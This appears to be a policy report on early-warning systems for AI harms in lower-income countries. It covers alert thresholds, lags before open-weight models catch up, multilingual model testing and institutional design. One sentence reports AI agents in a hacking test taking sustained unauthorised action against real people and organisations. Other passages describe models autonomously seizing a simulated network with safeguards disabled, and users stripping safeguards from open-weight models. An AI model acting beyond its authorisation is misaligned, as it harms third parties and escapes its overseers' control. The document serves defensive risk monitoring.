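The government should act when the chance of harm exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss avoided. Suppose a radio warning about a scam costs $2,000 and would save listeners $40,000 if the scam is real. The team should broadcast it if the chance that the scam is real is above 5 per cent, so an unchecked alert from the filter is enough. Limiting all mobile-money transfers for a week might cost traders $300,000 and prevent $500,000 of fraud, so the chance would have to be above 60 per cent, which only an alert that has passed the analyst's check would reach. The team can therefore broadcast the warning immediately and wait for the analyst's check before deciding whether to limit transfers.

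L is hard to estimate because few governments know how much a warning would save. The cost, C, is easy to underestimate. The flood bulletin on the morning of the Nepal disaster listed 30 districts as at some level of risk, which was normal for the monsoon, and Belbase writes that many people took such warnings as a matter of course. Every false alarm makes the next warning a little less effective, and C should include that loss of trust.

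False alarms can do harm that is not financial. If officials wrongly label a genuine recording of a candidate as fake two days before a vote, nobody can undo the damage afterwards. Those who lose money by acting on an alert are also often not those who benefit. A mobile operator that limits transfers protects its customers' savings but loses fees, so it will probably set the threshold too high if left to choose its own.

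### Thresholds that other fields have tested

Economists have tested alert thresholds against past crises. *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) proposed the signals approach, which tracks several indicators that tend to behave unusually before a currency collapses, such as exports and the real exchange rate (the exchange rate adjusted for prices). When an indicator crosses its threshold, it signals that a crisis may follow within 24 months. Kaminsky and colleagues chose the thresholds to balance the risk of many false signals against the risk of missing many crises.

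Economists rank such indicators by their noise-to-signal ratio, which is the share of calm months in which an indicator signals divided by the share of pre-crisis months in which it does. An indicator with a ratio of 1 is useless because it signals as often in calm months as before a crisis. The invented filter above has an excellent ratio of 0.05 ÷ 0.80, or about 0.06. Three-quarters of its alerts were still false because only one in 50 of the signals it screened was real, so a team should also check the positive predictive value.

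A threshold can only be properly tested on data that its designers had not seen. Berg and Pattillo's *Are Currency Crises Predictable?* (1999) tests how well three models proposed before 1997 would have predicted that year's Asian crisis if governments had used them in late 1996. Two gave no useful forecasts, and the third was "somewhat informative though still not reliable". *Safety from Currency Crashes* (2000) reports that, in the same test, the signals approach gave alarms in 25 per cent of the months before a crisis, and that 63 per cent of its alarms were false. A stricter setting, meant to reduce false alarms, caught only 4 per cent of those months. Edison's *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* is slightly more favourable about an extended version, which anticipated some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 but had several weaknesses.

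Economists had long records of exports and exchange rates from many countries, but a team starting to watch for AI fraud will have perhaps one year of complaints from one country, so its thresholds will be guesses at first. The team can check how bad they are by setting them on the older months and testing them on the latest ones. The results will almost always be worse than if the team tested the thresholds on the data used to set them, but they will be more realistic.

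Berg and Pattillo also raise the possibility that governments see a signal, change course and prevent the crisis. The signal then looks like a false alarm in the records. The same will happen when a bank blocks a scam after a warning and nobody loses money. A team should log what anyone did after each alert, or it may raise a threshold that was working.

Dengue, a viral fever spread by mosquitoes, is in some ways a closer model for AI threat warnings than currency crises are, because outbreaks recur and clinics can count cases by district. Staff using the WHO's dengue warning system calibrate its thresholds locally. They compare a district's past outbreaks with its earlier records of rainfall, temperature and suspected cases to find values that tended to precede outbreaks. Several alarms in a row call for a stronger response than one. A fraud desk could also set thresholds locally and respond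 more strongly to repeated alarms, since a threshold that suits Lagos would be far too high for a small town, and a single odd week rarely justifies more than a few phone calls.

### Borrowing phases from epidemics

No comparable test of thresholds exists for AI threats. The closest attempt is the six-phase model that researchers proposed in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* in April 2026. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments had to act on incomplete case counts, so health agencies sorted the situation into broad phases and matched measures to each. The model would do the same for each type of AI incident.

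| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded a case, perhaps because nobody is looking |
| Rare occurrence | Scattered cases at a very low rate |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Cases growing faster than use of the technology |
| Endemic, unmitigated | A steady, high rate that controls have not reduced |
| Endemic, mitigated | Cases continue, but at a lower rate and with less harm |
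| Rare, mitigated | Few and mild cases because controls work |

The phases are meant to help a small staff set priorities. Harms in the first two phases need only routine scanning, while those in the two unmitigated phases justify an immediate investigation. To assign a phase, the method corrects the incident counts for late reports, then adjusts for exposure and media attention where the data allow. The phase depends on how far the adjusted count is from its long-run average and on its slope over three months.

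The researchers tested the method on self-driving cars, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days. They assigned each month a phase from the news-based AI Incident Database and another from the official collision reports. The two matched in 15.3 per cent of months. Random agreement would have produced 9.7 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, expresses the excess over chance as a share of the largest possible excess:

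(15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7) = 0.062

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The phases could not match in 46 of the 85 months, because the database had no incidents in those months while companies reported at least one collision every month. The phases matched in 13 of the other 39 months, compared with about 8 expected by chance, which is still poor agreement.

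A news-based indicator can move in the wrong direction. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its service after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but a risk score based on news rose because journalists were writing more about Cruise.

The researchers argue that people who know the industry can do better with the same news data. They read the individual reports and identified Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its exit in 2023 as the turning points. The argument is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the researchers did the reading themselves, in the same paper in which they analysed the official records, and no independent panel repeated it.

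### Did the model see deepfakes coming?

The second case, deepfakes, has no official records for comparison. The researchers analysed 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They used the number of programmers who had "starred" eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a software-sharing website, to estimate the tools' availability, and Google searches to estimate media attention. After adjusting for both, they estimated that a lasting break occurred in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged in 2023.

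The model found the March 2022 break in hindsight, using data up to September 2025 to estimate the averages and trends that make that month stand out. An analyst working in spring 2022 would have had none of the later data and, on average, less than one new deepfake incident a month to look at. The researchers did not test what the model would have shown at the time, so they have not shown that it would have given a year's warning.

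The date is also unstable. When the researchers varied how quickly old GitHub stars lose weight, the main break moved to February 2022 or September 2021. When they let the model divide the period more finely, the jump to a high level came in January 2023, which is when the raw counts rose. Deepfake incidents moved to a higher level and stayed there in every run, but not every run gave an early warning.

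The tools that the researchers link to the break arrived too late to explain it. They write that March 2022 coincided with the mainstream release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion. According to Ecosyste.ms, a service that indexes open-source software, Roop's GitHub page was created on 28 May 2023 and FaceFusion's on 17 August 2023, 14 and 17 months after the break. *Generating and Detecting Various Types of Fake Image and Audio Content* (2025), a review of such tools, also dates both to the summer of 2023. The phase paper's own appendix credits Roop with a "2023 viral explosion".

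The phase labels can also mislead. In the finer version, the model labelled February to September 2025 "rare, mitigated", although those months averaged 13.2 incidents each, the most in the dataset. GitHub stars had grown so fast that the adjusted rate fell back to its long-run average. Three forecasting methods gave 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month for the following year, so it was unclear whether the problem was shrinking or growing.

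Poorer countries would have even less data. The AI Incident Database gains roughly one African record a month, so no statistical method can find a turning point in a single country's share. The researchers conclude that the phases should structure expert judgement without replacing it. A small team could use them as headings for a quarterly discussion of each threat. The researchers also suggest that any downgrade should wait until a decline has lasted several months, which is a good rule for any threshold because quiet months are often the result of late reporting.

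### Starting thresholds for four threats

Each of the four threats below needs a different kind of indicator. For fraud, a weekly threshold could let a team notice a sudden outbreak weeks earlier than a monthly one. If a scam normally produces 2 reports a month, 3 or more reports in one week will occur by chance a little over 1 per cent of the time. A team watching 20 such scams would have about one false alarm a month, the same as with a threshold of 5 reports a month.

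The rule for acting supports a much lower threshold before an election, because the loss from ethnic violence would be very large. One credible copy of a faked recording should be enough to start a check, though publishing a verdict should still require strong evidence.

Tracking the loss of outsourcing jobs requires indicators that most labour ministries do not watch. *The Global South AI Labor Index*, a policy brief, argues that in poorer countries AI will lead to falling pay, shorter hours and a shift to informal work before it raises unemployment. The reasoning is sound, because a Kenyan who loses a call-centre job and starts driving a motorcycle taxi still counts as employed. The brief proposes scoring informal work, pay, young people's entry into jobs, exposure to AI, underemployment and digital readiness from 0 to 100, with a three-year average as the baseline. Each score would carry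 a label for the quality of its data.

Nobody has tested the index, and its overall score could hide a warning sign in one indicator. With equal weights, if the score for pay jumped from 50 to 90 and the other five stayed at 50, the total would rise only to about 57. A ministry should therefore read the scores separately. Pay also falls for reasons unrelated to AI, such as inflation, so it helps to compare call centres with an industry that AI has barely affected. Surveys may be too small for this comparison. If a survey covers 100 call-centre workers whose pay typically differs from the average by half, its estimate of average pay could be wrong by 10 per cent either way. Payroll records from the ten largest employers would be better.

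Errors in public algorithms are the easiest to measure, provided that the government draws a random sample instead of waiting for complaints. In Telangana, the court-ordered recheck of cancelled food cards found about 7.5 per cent of applicants eligible. Suppose that officials had visited the families behind 200 randomly chosen cancelled cards each month. If 2 per cent of cancellations were wrong, which a ministry might accept as ordinary clerical error, they would expect to find 4 mistakes and would find 9 or more only about 2 per cent of the time. If 7.5 per cent were wrong, they would expect 15 and would find 9 or more over 95 per cent of the time. An alert set at 9 mistakes would very probably have revealed the problem in the first month.

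The thresholds in the table are untested starting points, and a team should replace them once it has a year of its own figures.

| Threat | Moves early | Moves late | Check when | Act when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud with cloned voices | Reports from people who hung up on an impostor | Losses reported by banks and mobile operators | 3 reports of one new script in a week, or 5 in a month against a usual 2 | Staff confirm two unconnected cases: send text and radio warnings |
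| Election deepfakes | Copies of one recording reaching tip lines from several districts | Share of voters who have heard it; threats and violence | 1 credible copy in the last two weeks before the vote; 3 in a week at other times | Independent fact-checkers find strong evidence of faking: publish the verdict and the evidence |
| Lost outsourcing jobs | Pay, hours and new hires at call centres; share of workers in informal jobs | Unemployment rate | Pay falls 5% relative to a comparison industry in one quarter | The fall lasts two quarters and large employers confirm lost contracts: start income support and retraining |
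| Errors in public algorithms | Wrong decisions in a monthly random sample; decisions that staff overrule | Successful appeals and court cases | 9 or more errors in 200 decisions, where 4 are normal | A second look finds a shared cause: stop automatic cut-offs and recheck earlier ones |

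## Advance signs from AI models themselves

The gauges on the Bhote Kosi could give people downstream a few hours' notice at best. Some AI threats may give several months' notice, because a new ability usually appears in a few expensive models before criminals can use it cheaply and without supervision. Testers publish much of what those models can do, so a team in a poor country can anticipate some threats without running its own tests.

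### How an ability spreads

A few companies build frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Most of them keep a model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work, on their own servers, so they can refuse users' requests, look for misuse and close accounts. Public bodies and researchers test the model and publish what it can do. Some months later, another company releases an open-weight model that does about as well, and anyone can download it. This release is permanent, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Users can strip out the safeguards and run copies on private machines that nobody monitors. Prices then fall until people with little money can afford the same abilities.

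One set of hacking skills has already gone through all these steps. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones that usually need more than ten years' experience. Four months later, in June, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2 with open weights, and it did about as well at every level of difficulty. On a longer test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a Claude model from November 2025. AISI therefore estimates the lag in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

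Estimates of the lag in general AI ability are similar. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites a September estimate by Mozilla of three to six months and suggests the gap could widen to nine. American export rules have made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips, and Western companies are getting better at stopping rivals from training on their models' output.

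Trend lines are a poor guide to when the gap will close. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) drew one in June through the scores on a single index, and it showed the gap closing on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka put the better-placed of those two models three months behind. Dborin did not take the date seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months.

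These lags also measure only the age of the newest frontier model that open-weight models can match today. Matching the next one may take longer, particularly after a big jump. AISI saw such jumps in April 2026 in two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warns that its lag estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will make the same jumps.

A few months can also make a large difference in ability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks frontier models complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model five months behind can handle tasks only about half as long. AISI's estimate three months earlier was 8 months, and models released after February exceeded the faster trend.

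### How fast the price falls

AISI also compared the models' costs. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Work that cost $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5 cost $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but the real cost of running an open-weight model depends on who hosts it.

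DeepSeek V4-Pro was the cheapest model, but it did worse on the long simulated attack than a second-rank Claude model released seven months earlier. These figures cover two pairs of models on hacking tasks, so they don't show how fast AI in general is getting cheaper. They do suggest that price will rarely hold back criminals for long once an open-weight model can carry out an attack.

### A test that fell early

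AISI announced the newest ability in this chain on 1 December 2026. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models had to take control of a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which had strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. In April, the best model had only just managed to take over a small, weakly defended network.

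The median cost of a successful run fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out about two months later. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, some of its software lacked recent security updates, and a setup error let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into. The result is therefore weak evidence that the same models could break into a well-run bank, but many organisations in poorer countries are probably easier targets than Zero Energy was.

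### Turning test results into a calendar

Suppose a team of three in Lusaka reads AISI's announcement. It writes the ability down in plain words (a model can take over a well-protected company network without human help) and notes that the first model known to have it came out in September 2026. Adding a lag of four months gives January 2027, AISI's upper figure of seven gives April, and the longest estimate of nine gives June. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects comparable ability in open-weight models "during 2027", which is less precise but consistent with these dates.

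The team needs local knowledge to fill in the rest of the entry. It lists the organisations in Zambia that the ability would threaten and chooses a sign that would show the threat had arrived. The table shows what the team's calendar might look like in December 2026, using a lag of four to nine months. The contents of the local columns are invented.

| Ability | First seen | Expected in open-weight models | Most exposed in Zambia | Sign that it has arrived |
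|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attacks on single systems | February 2026 | Arrived in June 2026 | Small firms with old software | Break-ins within days of a flaw becoming public |
| Taking over a weakly defended network | April 2026 | August 2026 to January 2027 | District hospitals, savings groups | Attackers gain full control within hours of getting in |
| Taking over a well-protected network | September 2026 | January to June 2027 | Electricity and mobile-money companies | Break-ins through flaws that nobody knew about |
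| Convincing scam calls in Bemba | Nobody has published a test | Unknown | Mobile-money users | Hotline reports of fluent calls from strangers |

The empty entry in the last row is useful because it shows the team what to test for itself.

The team should start counting from a model's release, not the day it reads about the test. AISI published the Zero Energy result at least two months after GPT-6 Astra came out, which could be half of a four-month lag. OpenAI gave an earlier sign in August, when it announced that it could not rule out that the coming model would reach "Critical", the highest level on its scale for hacking ability. Reading the main developers' safety announcements takes perhaps an hour a week and would have brought the Zambian entry forward by more than three months.

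Those months are useful because some defences take time to put in place. Haigh advises organisations to replace or take offline any internet-facing systems they cannot update or monitor. A power company cannot do either quickly, and it may have to wait for the next budget.

### Where the calendar fails

The experts who build the tests also misjudge when models will pass them. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. The team should therefore revise its calendar at least every quarter and treat the early end of each window as a real possibility.

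Published tests also understate what the best models can do. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's description of the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Testers limit how much computing a model may use on a task, and AISI has found that raising the limit improves models' scores. Companies also have stronger models that outsiders have not tested. Criminals seldom have access to those, but a thief who stole one would get its abilities without the usual delay.

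A more common problem is that people can misuse a company's model without waiting for an open-weight one. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6 Astra to paying ChatGPT users and developers within days of the launch. A fraudster in Lagos with a subscription would then have had it almost as early as a bank in London. Only the company's safeguards could stop him from misusing it, so the wait for an open-weight model gives time to prepare only for uses that a company can recognise and block.

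Hacking is often recognisable, but a request to translate a polite message from "your bank" into Yoruba looks like ordinary office work. The lead time for this kind of fraud may be close to zero. AISI states that its lag estimate covers only hacking.

Tests measure only what somebody thought to test. Laboratories have probably not tested for anything like the loan apps that harass borrowers in Abidjan. Tests can also surprise the people running them. In a routine hacking test in 2026, AISI found that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Test results therefore cannot replace reports to a hotline.

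Finally, an ability may arrive without anyone in the country wanting to use it. An attacker must still get into the network, avoid the people watching it and have some way to profit. A gang that makes good money from SIM swaps has little reason to learn anything harder. A date in the calendar is the earliest plausible time for a threat, so a public warning on that date would often be a false alarm. The team can instead lower its threshold for investigating from that date. If it normally investigates after three unexplained break-ins, for example, it could investigate after one.

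### Why models need testing locally

A team can learn more about some threats by testing the models that people in its country already use. This means asking the models the questions that local people ask, in the languages they use, and having someone who knows the subject check the answers. Foreign testers are unlikely to do this. According to a Brookings essay on African safety research, more models now work in many languages, but testers still mostly use English. AISI's *RealityTest*, a June 2026 test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked, covers five languages, while Nigeria alone has several hundred.

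The risk is greatest in low-resource languages, which have little digital text for a model to learn from. Models and their safeguards usually work worse in these languages, much as Meta's moderation did in Ethiopia. A team in Lusaka will probably find no published figure for how much worse a given chatbot is in Bemba, and a figure for another language would be a weak substitute. The gap depends on the model and the kind of question as well as on how much text exists.

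The setting can matter as much as the language. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Sub-Saharan Africa has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, about a third of what the WHO considers necessary, and only 40 per cent of its health facilities have reliable electricity. A test that assumes a doctor will read and correct every answer would make the tools look safer than they would be in a clinic where one nurse sees eighty patients a day.

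### An African framework for severe risks

*Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu et al., 2026) applies this reasoning to disasters. It defines a severe AI risk as one that could kill or seriously injure thousands of people, or cost a country 5 per cent of its yearly output. The harm must also be sudden, and it must be harm that would not have happened without frontier AI.

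The 5 per cent rule improves on the developers' own thresholds, which are typically hundreds of billions of dollars. A loss of $200 billion would be about 6 per cent of Britain's yearly output but 150 per cent of Kenya's. Under the rule, a loss of about $6.5 billion would count as severe in Kenya, as would a loss of about $40 million in São Tomé and Príncipe.

The rule that AI must be indispensable is harder to apply. Ireri and colleagues want to draw lessons from past mass violence in which technology spread inflammatory messages faster than institutions could respond. If AI-written messages played a part in the next such episode, it would be very hard to show that the violence would not have happened without them. The definition also excludes nearly all the cases a fraud desk handles. Kenya's estimated SIM-swap losses in 2025, for example, were about 1/1,700 of the definition's threshold.

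Even so, the paper's approach to threat models is useful for smaller harms. A threat model is a structured account of how a harm could happen. Ireri and colleagues build theirs from a source of danger, a weakness that lets it in, and the people and systems it would reach. They use the WHO's malaria eradication campaign of the 1950s and 1960s as an example. The disease was the same everywhere, but a strategy that worked in other regions failed in much of Africa, where health services were weak and the affected areas very large.

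They then suggest methods to suit conditions that are common in African countries:

| Condition | Method | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Little money | Reference class forecasting and scenario planning | Looks up how similar past events turned out, adjusts for what is new about AI, and checks whether its plans would hold in several possible futures |
| Few people online | Scenario planning | Traces how harm could reach people who never use AI, for example through radio or text messages |
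| Few AI specialists | Structured expert elicitation | Asks AI experts, perhaps abroad, what models will be able to do, and local doctors or conflict analysts what would follow |
| Weak government | System-theoretic process analysis | Looks for places where human control could fail, such as a power cut that stops staff from overruling the software |
| Armed conflict | Hybrid threat modelling | Combines several methods and includes grievances, armed groups and distrust of the security forces |

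Ireri and colleagues did not test these methods, so the matches are suggestions. The match for countries with few AI specialists looks the most practical. It doesn't require anyone who understands both transformers and cholera, and its usual form gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. A team with no budget could start with reference classes, which need only desk research.

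### Are African failures different?

Misalignment means that a model fails to do what people intended, for example by finding a loophole in the goal that its developers set. Ireri and colleagues asked whether Africa might produce its own kinds of misalignment. They concluded that it probably would not and is more likely to expose universal failures. Training uses the same mathematics everywhere, and models used in Africa have the same basic designs as those used elsewhere. African data do differ, but the researchers see them as part of the general range of human behaviour. When people in Africa use a model trained mostly on other data, the mismatch can bring out a flaw that was already there.

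The argument is convincing about mechanisms, but it is partly a matter of definition, because a safeguard that fails only in Oromo is a local problem for the person it harms, even if the underlying cause is universal. The conclusion is still useful. If a failure found in Addis Ababa reveals a flaw that could also appear in Lyon, the developer has a reason to fix it and perhaps to help pay for the testing. African testers could use that bargaining power. According to the Brookings essay, Sienka Dounia, a co-author of the paper, said that requests for access to models had met with scepticism.

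### What a small test costs

Ireri and colleagues recommend testing in tiers. A small, cheap model does most of the work, such as sorting thousands of replies, and sends only the difficult cases to an expensive frontier model. Teams can save more by using free tools such as Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software, and by compressing open-weight models so that they run on cheaper machines. The approach is weaker in low-resource languages, because the small model may understand Bemba no better than the model under test. Native speakers should check at least a sample of the replies it marks as safe.

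The paper overstates the cost of using commercial models. It gives a price of at least $10 per million output tokens (the word fragments a model produces) and says a project needing 50 million tokens could reach $6,000 a month. At $10 per million, 50 million tokens cost $500. A cost of $6,000 would require twelve such projects or a price of $120 per million.

Owning the hardware is far more expensive. Ireri and colleagues estimate that a machine costs $4,500 to $9,000 for a mid-size open-weight model and $40,000 to $300,000 or more for the largest models. The Brookings essay cites a survey of African data scientists in which 1 per cent had a suitable processor on site, 4 per cent paid for one online, and the rest used ordinary laptops or free services. A small team should therefore pay by the token, at least at first.

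For a modest test, a team might put 300 questions in each of English, Bemba, Nyanja and Tonga to the three assistants that Zambians use most, including free versions inside messaging apps. This would produce 3,600 replies. Some questions would be everyday ones, such as how to treat a feverish child or what to do when a caller asks for a mobile-money PIN. Others would be requests that a model ought to refuse. The budget below assumes invented but plausible figures of $10 an hour for staff and 1,000 tokens per reply.

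| Task | Working | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Translating the questions | 900 translations at 10 minutes each | $1,500 |
| Checking the translations | 900 at 5 minutes each | $750 |
| Grading every reply by hand | 3,600 replies at 2 minutes each | $1,200 |
| Fees for the models | 3.6 million tokens at $10 per million | $36 |
| Total | | About $3,500 |

Nearly all the money goes to people. The fees would stay under $400 even if the models used ten times as many tokens, which could happen because they tend to split words in unfamiliar languages into more tokens.

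A test of this size can find large gaps but not small ones. Suppose an assistant gives harmful replies to 15 of the 300 questions in English and 36 in Bemba. If it were equally safe in both languages, a difference that large would occur by chance only about once in 500 tests. With 24 harmful replies in Bemba, the difference would occur by chance about once in seven tests, and the team would need to ask more questions before telling anyone that the assistant was less safe in Bemba.

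Ireri and colleagues warn that very detailed local tests can arrive too late to influence decisions. Reusing the questions helps, because once they are translated, testing another model or a new version takes about 40 hours of grading and costs a little over $400. The team could run the test within a week or two of each major release, and add questions whenever the hotline hears of a new scam.

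## Who should run the system

An early-warning system needs an organisation to run its parts, such as a hotline, alert thresholds and chatbot tests in Bemba. The organisation's legal status determines which records its staff may request, who reads their warnings, and whether outsiders can see how they use the data. Few countries have chosen such an organisation for AI, so the evidence comes mostly from older institutions that do similar work and from AI bodies too new to have much of a record.

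### Five tests for a home

The body that runs the system needs the legal power to require data. A fraud team can ask a mobile operator how many SIM swaps it reversed last month, but an operator that fears embarrassment will find reasons to delay unless the law requires it to answer.

The operator needs technical skill, including knowledge of local languages. At a February 2026 event recorded in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation said that the words for "waters have broken" in some languages translate literally as "thrown away water". A health chatbot can therefore miss an emergency that a midwife would recognise. The operator also needs to do basic checks. South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026 after readers found AI-generated references in it, according to iAfrica's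 *Lawyers Hub and AFD Report Urges Africa-Europe Reset on AI Governance* (2026).

The body that runs the system should be independent enough to publish findings that embarrass a minister, a bank or one of its own funders, and permanent enough to outlast the next election or grant. Permanence matters because setting warning thresholds requires at least a year of local records, which tend to be lost when an office closes.

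The last test is whether the operator can reach the people who decide how to respond. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) gives the example of landslide warnings, whose usefulness depends on the state's ability to get them from a dashboard to a village. For fraud, the operator might need the mobile number of someone who can freeze an account on a Sunday.

Independence is harder to add later than skill or access to data, because it would constrain the people who would have to grant it. A country can hire or borrow skilled people within months, and it can gain access to data through a new law or, more quickly, through a condition in an operator's licence.

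### How the candidates compare

A computer security incident response team has the best channels for reports. It already has staff on duty and contacts at banks and power companies, and some teams, such as India's, can require reports. Segun and colleagues counted 39 African countries with cybersecurity or cybercrime laws, so many teams would have some legal basis for the work. But these teams look for attacks on networks, and a faulty welfare algorithm isn't one. The family that lost its food card probably wouldn't think to call them. Many teams also work closely with the security services, which would put off a journalist with a suspicious recording.

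An AI safety institute has the skill to test models but usually has no right to anyone's records. Orembo (2026), a member of the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy, notes in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* that even the institutes' access to models depends on voluntary arrangements with the companies that build them. The institutes are also new, and several have already changed their names and priorities. Most poor countries don't have an institute, and Urvashi Aneja, founder of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, told the February event that many are unlikely to get one soon.

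Telecoms regulators can get good data because they can write reporting duties into mobile operators' licences. Kenya's Communications Authority hosts the national incident response team and runs a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out new AI products under supervision. Their weakness is a lack of independence. The Kenyan government ordered an internet shutdown during the protests of June 2024, according to Tombe and Kilungu (2026) in *Priorities for Africa*. A regulator that has to pass on such orders will struggle to persuade activists that its hotline is safe. A central bank would score about the same, with better data on fraud losses and less hostility from activists.

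Data-protection authorities are among the few relevant bodies that most African countries already have. iAfrica reports 39 in operation, up from fewer than 10 in 2015. They can inspect how a company or ministry handles personal data, but their job is to limit its collection. An authority that ran a large data collection of its own would have to regulate itself, so it would be better suited to auditing the system than running it.

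A statistics office is permanent and used to handling confidential records, and statistics laws commonly forbid it to pass an individual's answers to the police. But it is slow, and banks don't have staff on call at night to respond to it. These weaknesses hardly matter for tracking falling pay in call centres, which takes months to show up.

Universities and non-profit observatories have the most freedom to publish but the least right to data. When Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, the software behind Telangana's cancelled food cards, it could not get access to the system, so it published its method and human-rights findings instead. Some researchers get access by invitation. GobLab, a unit of Chile's Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, has worked with public agencies since 2021 to assess more than a dozen of their models. It publishes case summaries rather than full audit reports,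 which may be a condition of being invited.

A regional body can split the cost of expensive work, such as language benchmarks, among many countries, and no single government can easily silence it. But it has no power over banks in those countries, and its warnings must go through each national government before anyone acts.

The ratings in the table are judgements about a typical lower-middle-income country. A particular country's bodies may do much better or worse.

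| Body | Access to data | Skill | Independence | Permanence | Route to decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident response team | Medium, mostly attacks | Strong on networks | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| AI safety institute | Weak | Strong on models | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Telecoms regulator | Strong | Medium | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Data-protection authority | Medium | Medium | Medium | Strong | Medium |
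| Statistics office | Strong but slow | Strong on counting, weak on AI | Medium | Strong | Weak |
| University or non-profit observatory | Weak | Strong | Strong, except towards funders | Weak | Weak |
| Regional body | Weak | Medium | Strong towards any one government | Medium | Weak |

No candidate passes all five tests, so a small country would do better to divide the work by threat. The central bank or the incident response team could handle fraud. Independent fact-checkers should judge election recordings. The statistics office could track call-centre pay.

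Reports of errors in public algorithms should go to an ombudsman or the state auditor, because otherwise the ministry that bought the software would be judging its own purchase. Colombia took a step in this direction in September 2025, when its ombudsman and its Office of the Attorney General issued a binding directive that requires public bodies to disclose the purpose, data and developer of their algorithms.

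Dividing the work makes it harder to spot a gang that uses the same cloned voice for fraud and for election rumours, because the gang would appear in two sets of files. One person, probably at the central bank, should read a short monthly note from each body and look for such overlaps.

### What exists at the end of 2026

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest count, covering 135 countries. Only 25 of them have monitoring and evaluation reports or platforms, and another count in the same index gives 22 with monitoring systems. Both figures probably overstate how many governments track harm, because the index is based on evidence that governments are carrying out their own AI policies. A yearly progress report on a national strategy could qualify without recording any harm. By comparison, 70 countries had run training courses or workshops.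 The evidence stops at September 2025, so the index does not cover anything governments have set up since.

Kenya has gone furthest in joining international work on AI safety. The ITU lists it among the countries with an AI safety institute, but Segun and colleagues found in August 2025 that no African country had a dedicated one. Kenya did have a seat in the international network of such institutes, represented by its technology envoy, Philip Thigo. Thigo calls Kenya the network's only member from the Global South. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also count Singapore, but it is a high-income country, so Kenya is the only low- or middle-income member on either count. A bill proposed in 2026 would create an AI Commissioner, which could give Kenya a domestic body to match its seat in the network.

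Other African governments have started more recently. Rwanda approved a National AI Agency in June 2026 (Whitehead 2026, *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency*). Eswatini's standards authority and the company AICE Africa launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre on 27 October. According to The Standard's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*, the centre will train auditors and regulators, and the partners have proposed a testing laboratory. A standards authority is permanent and already inspects products, but it rarely has to issue urgent warnings. Zimbabwe's 2026 strategy proposes several bodies, none of which is operating yet.

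India announced an AI safety institute in January 2025, designed as a hub that shares work among universities and research centres. In November 2025 its electronics ministry published governance guidelines that proposed a national database of AI incidents. India's existing fraud line, incident response team and fact-checkers' tip line could feed it, though the difficult part would be getting the three organisations to use the same categories.

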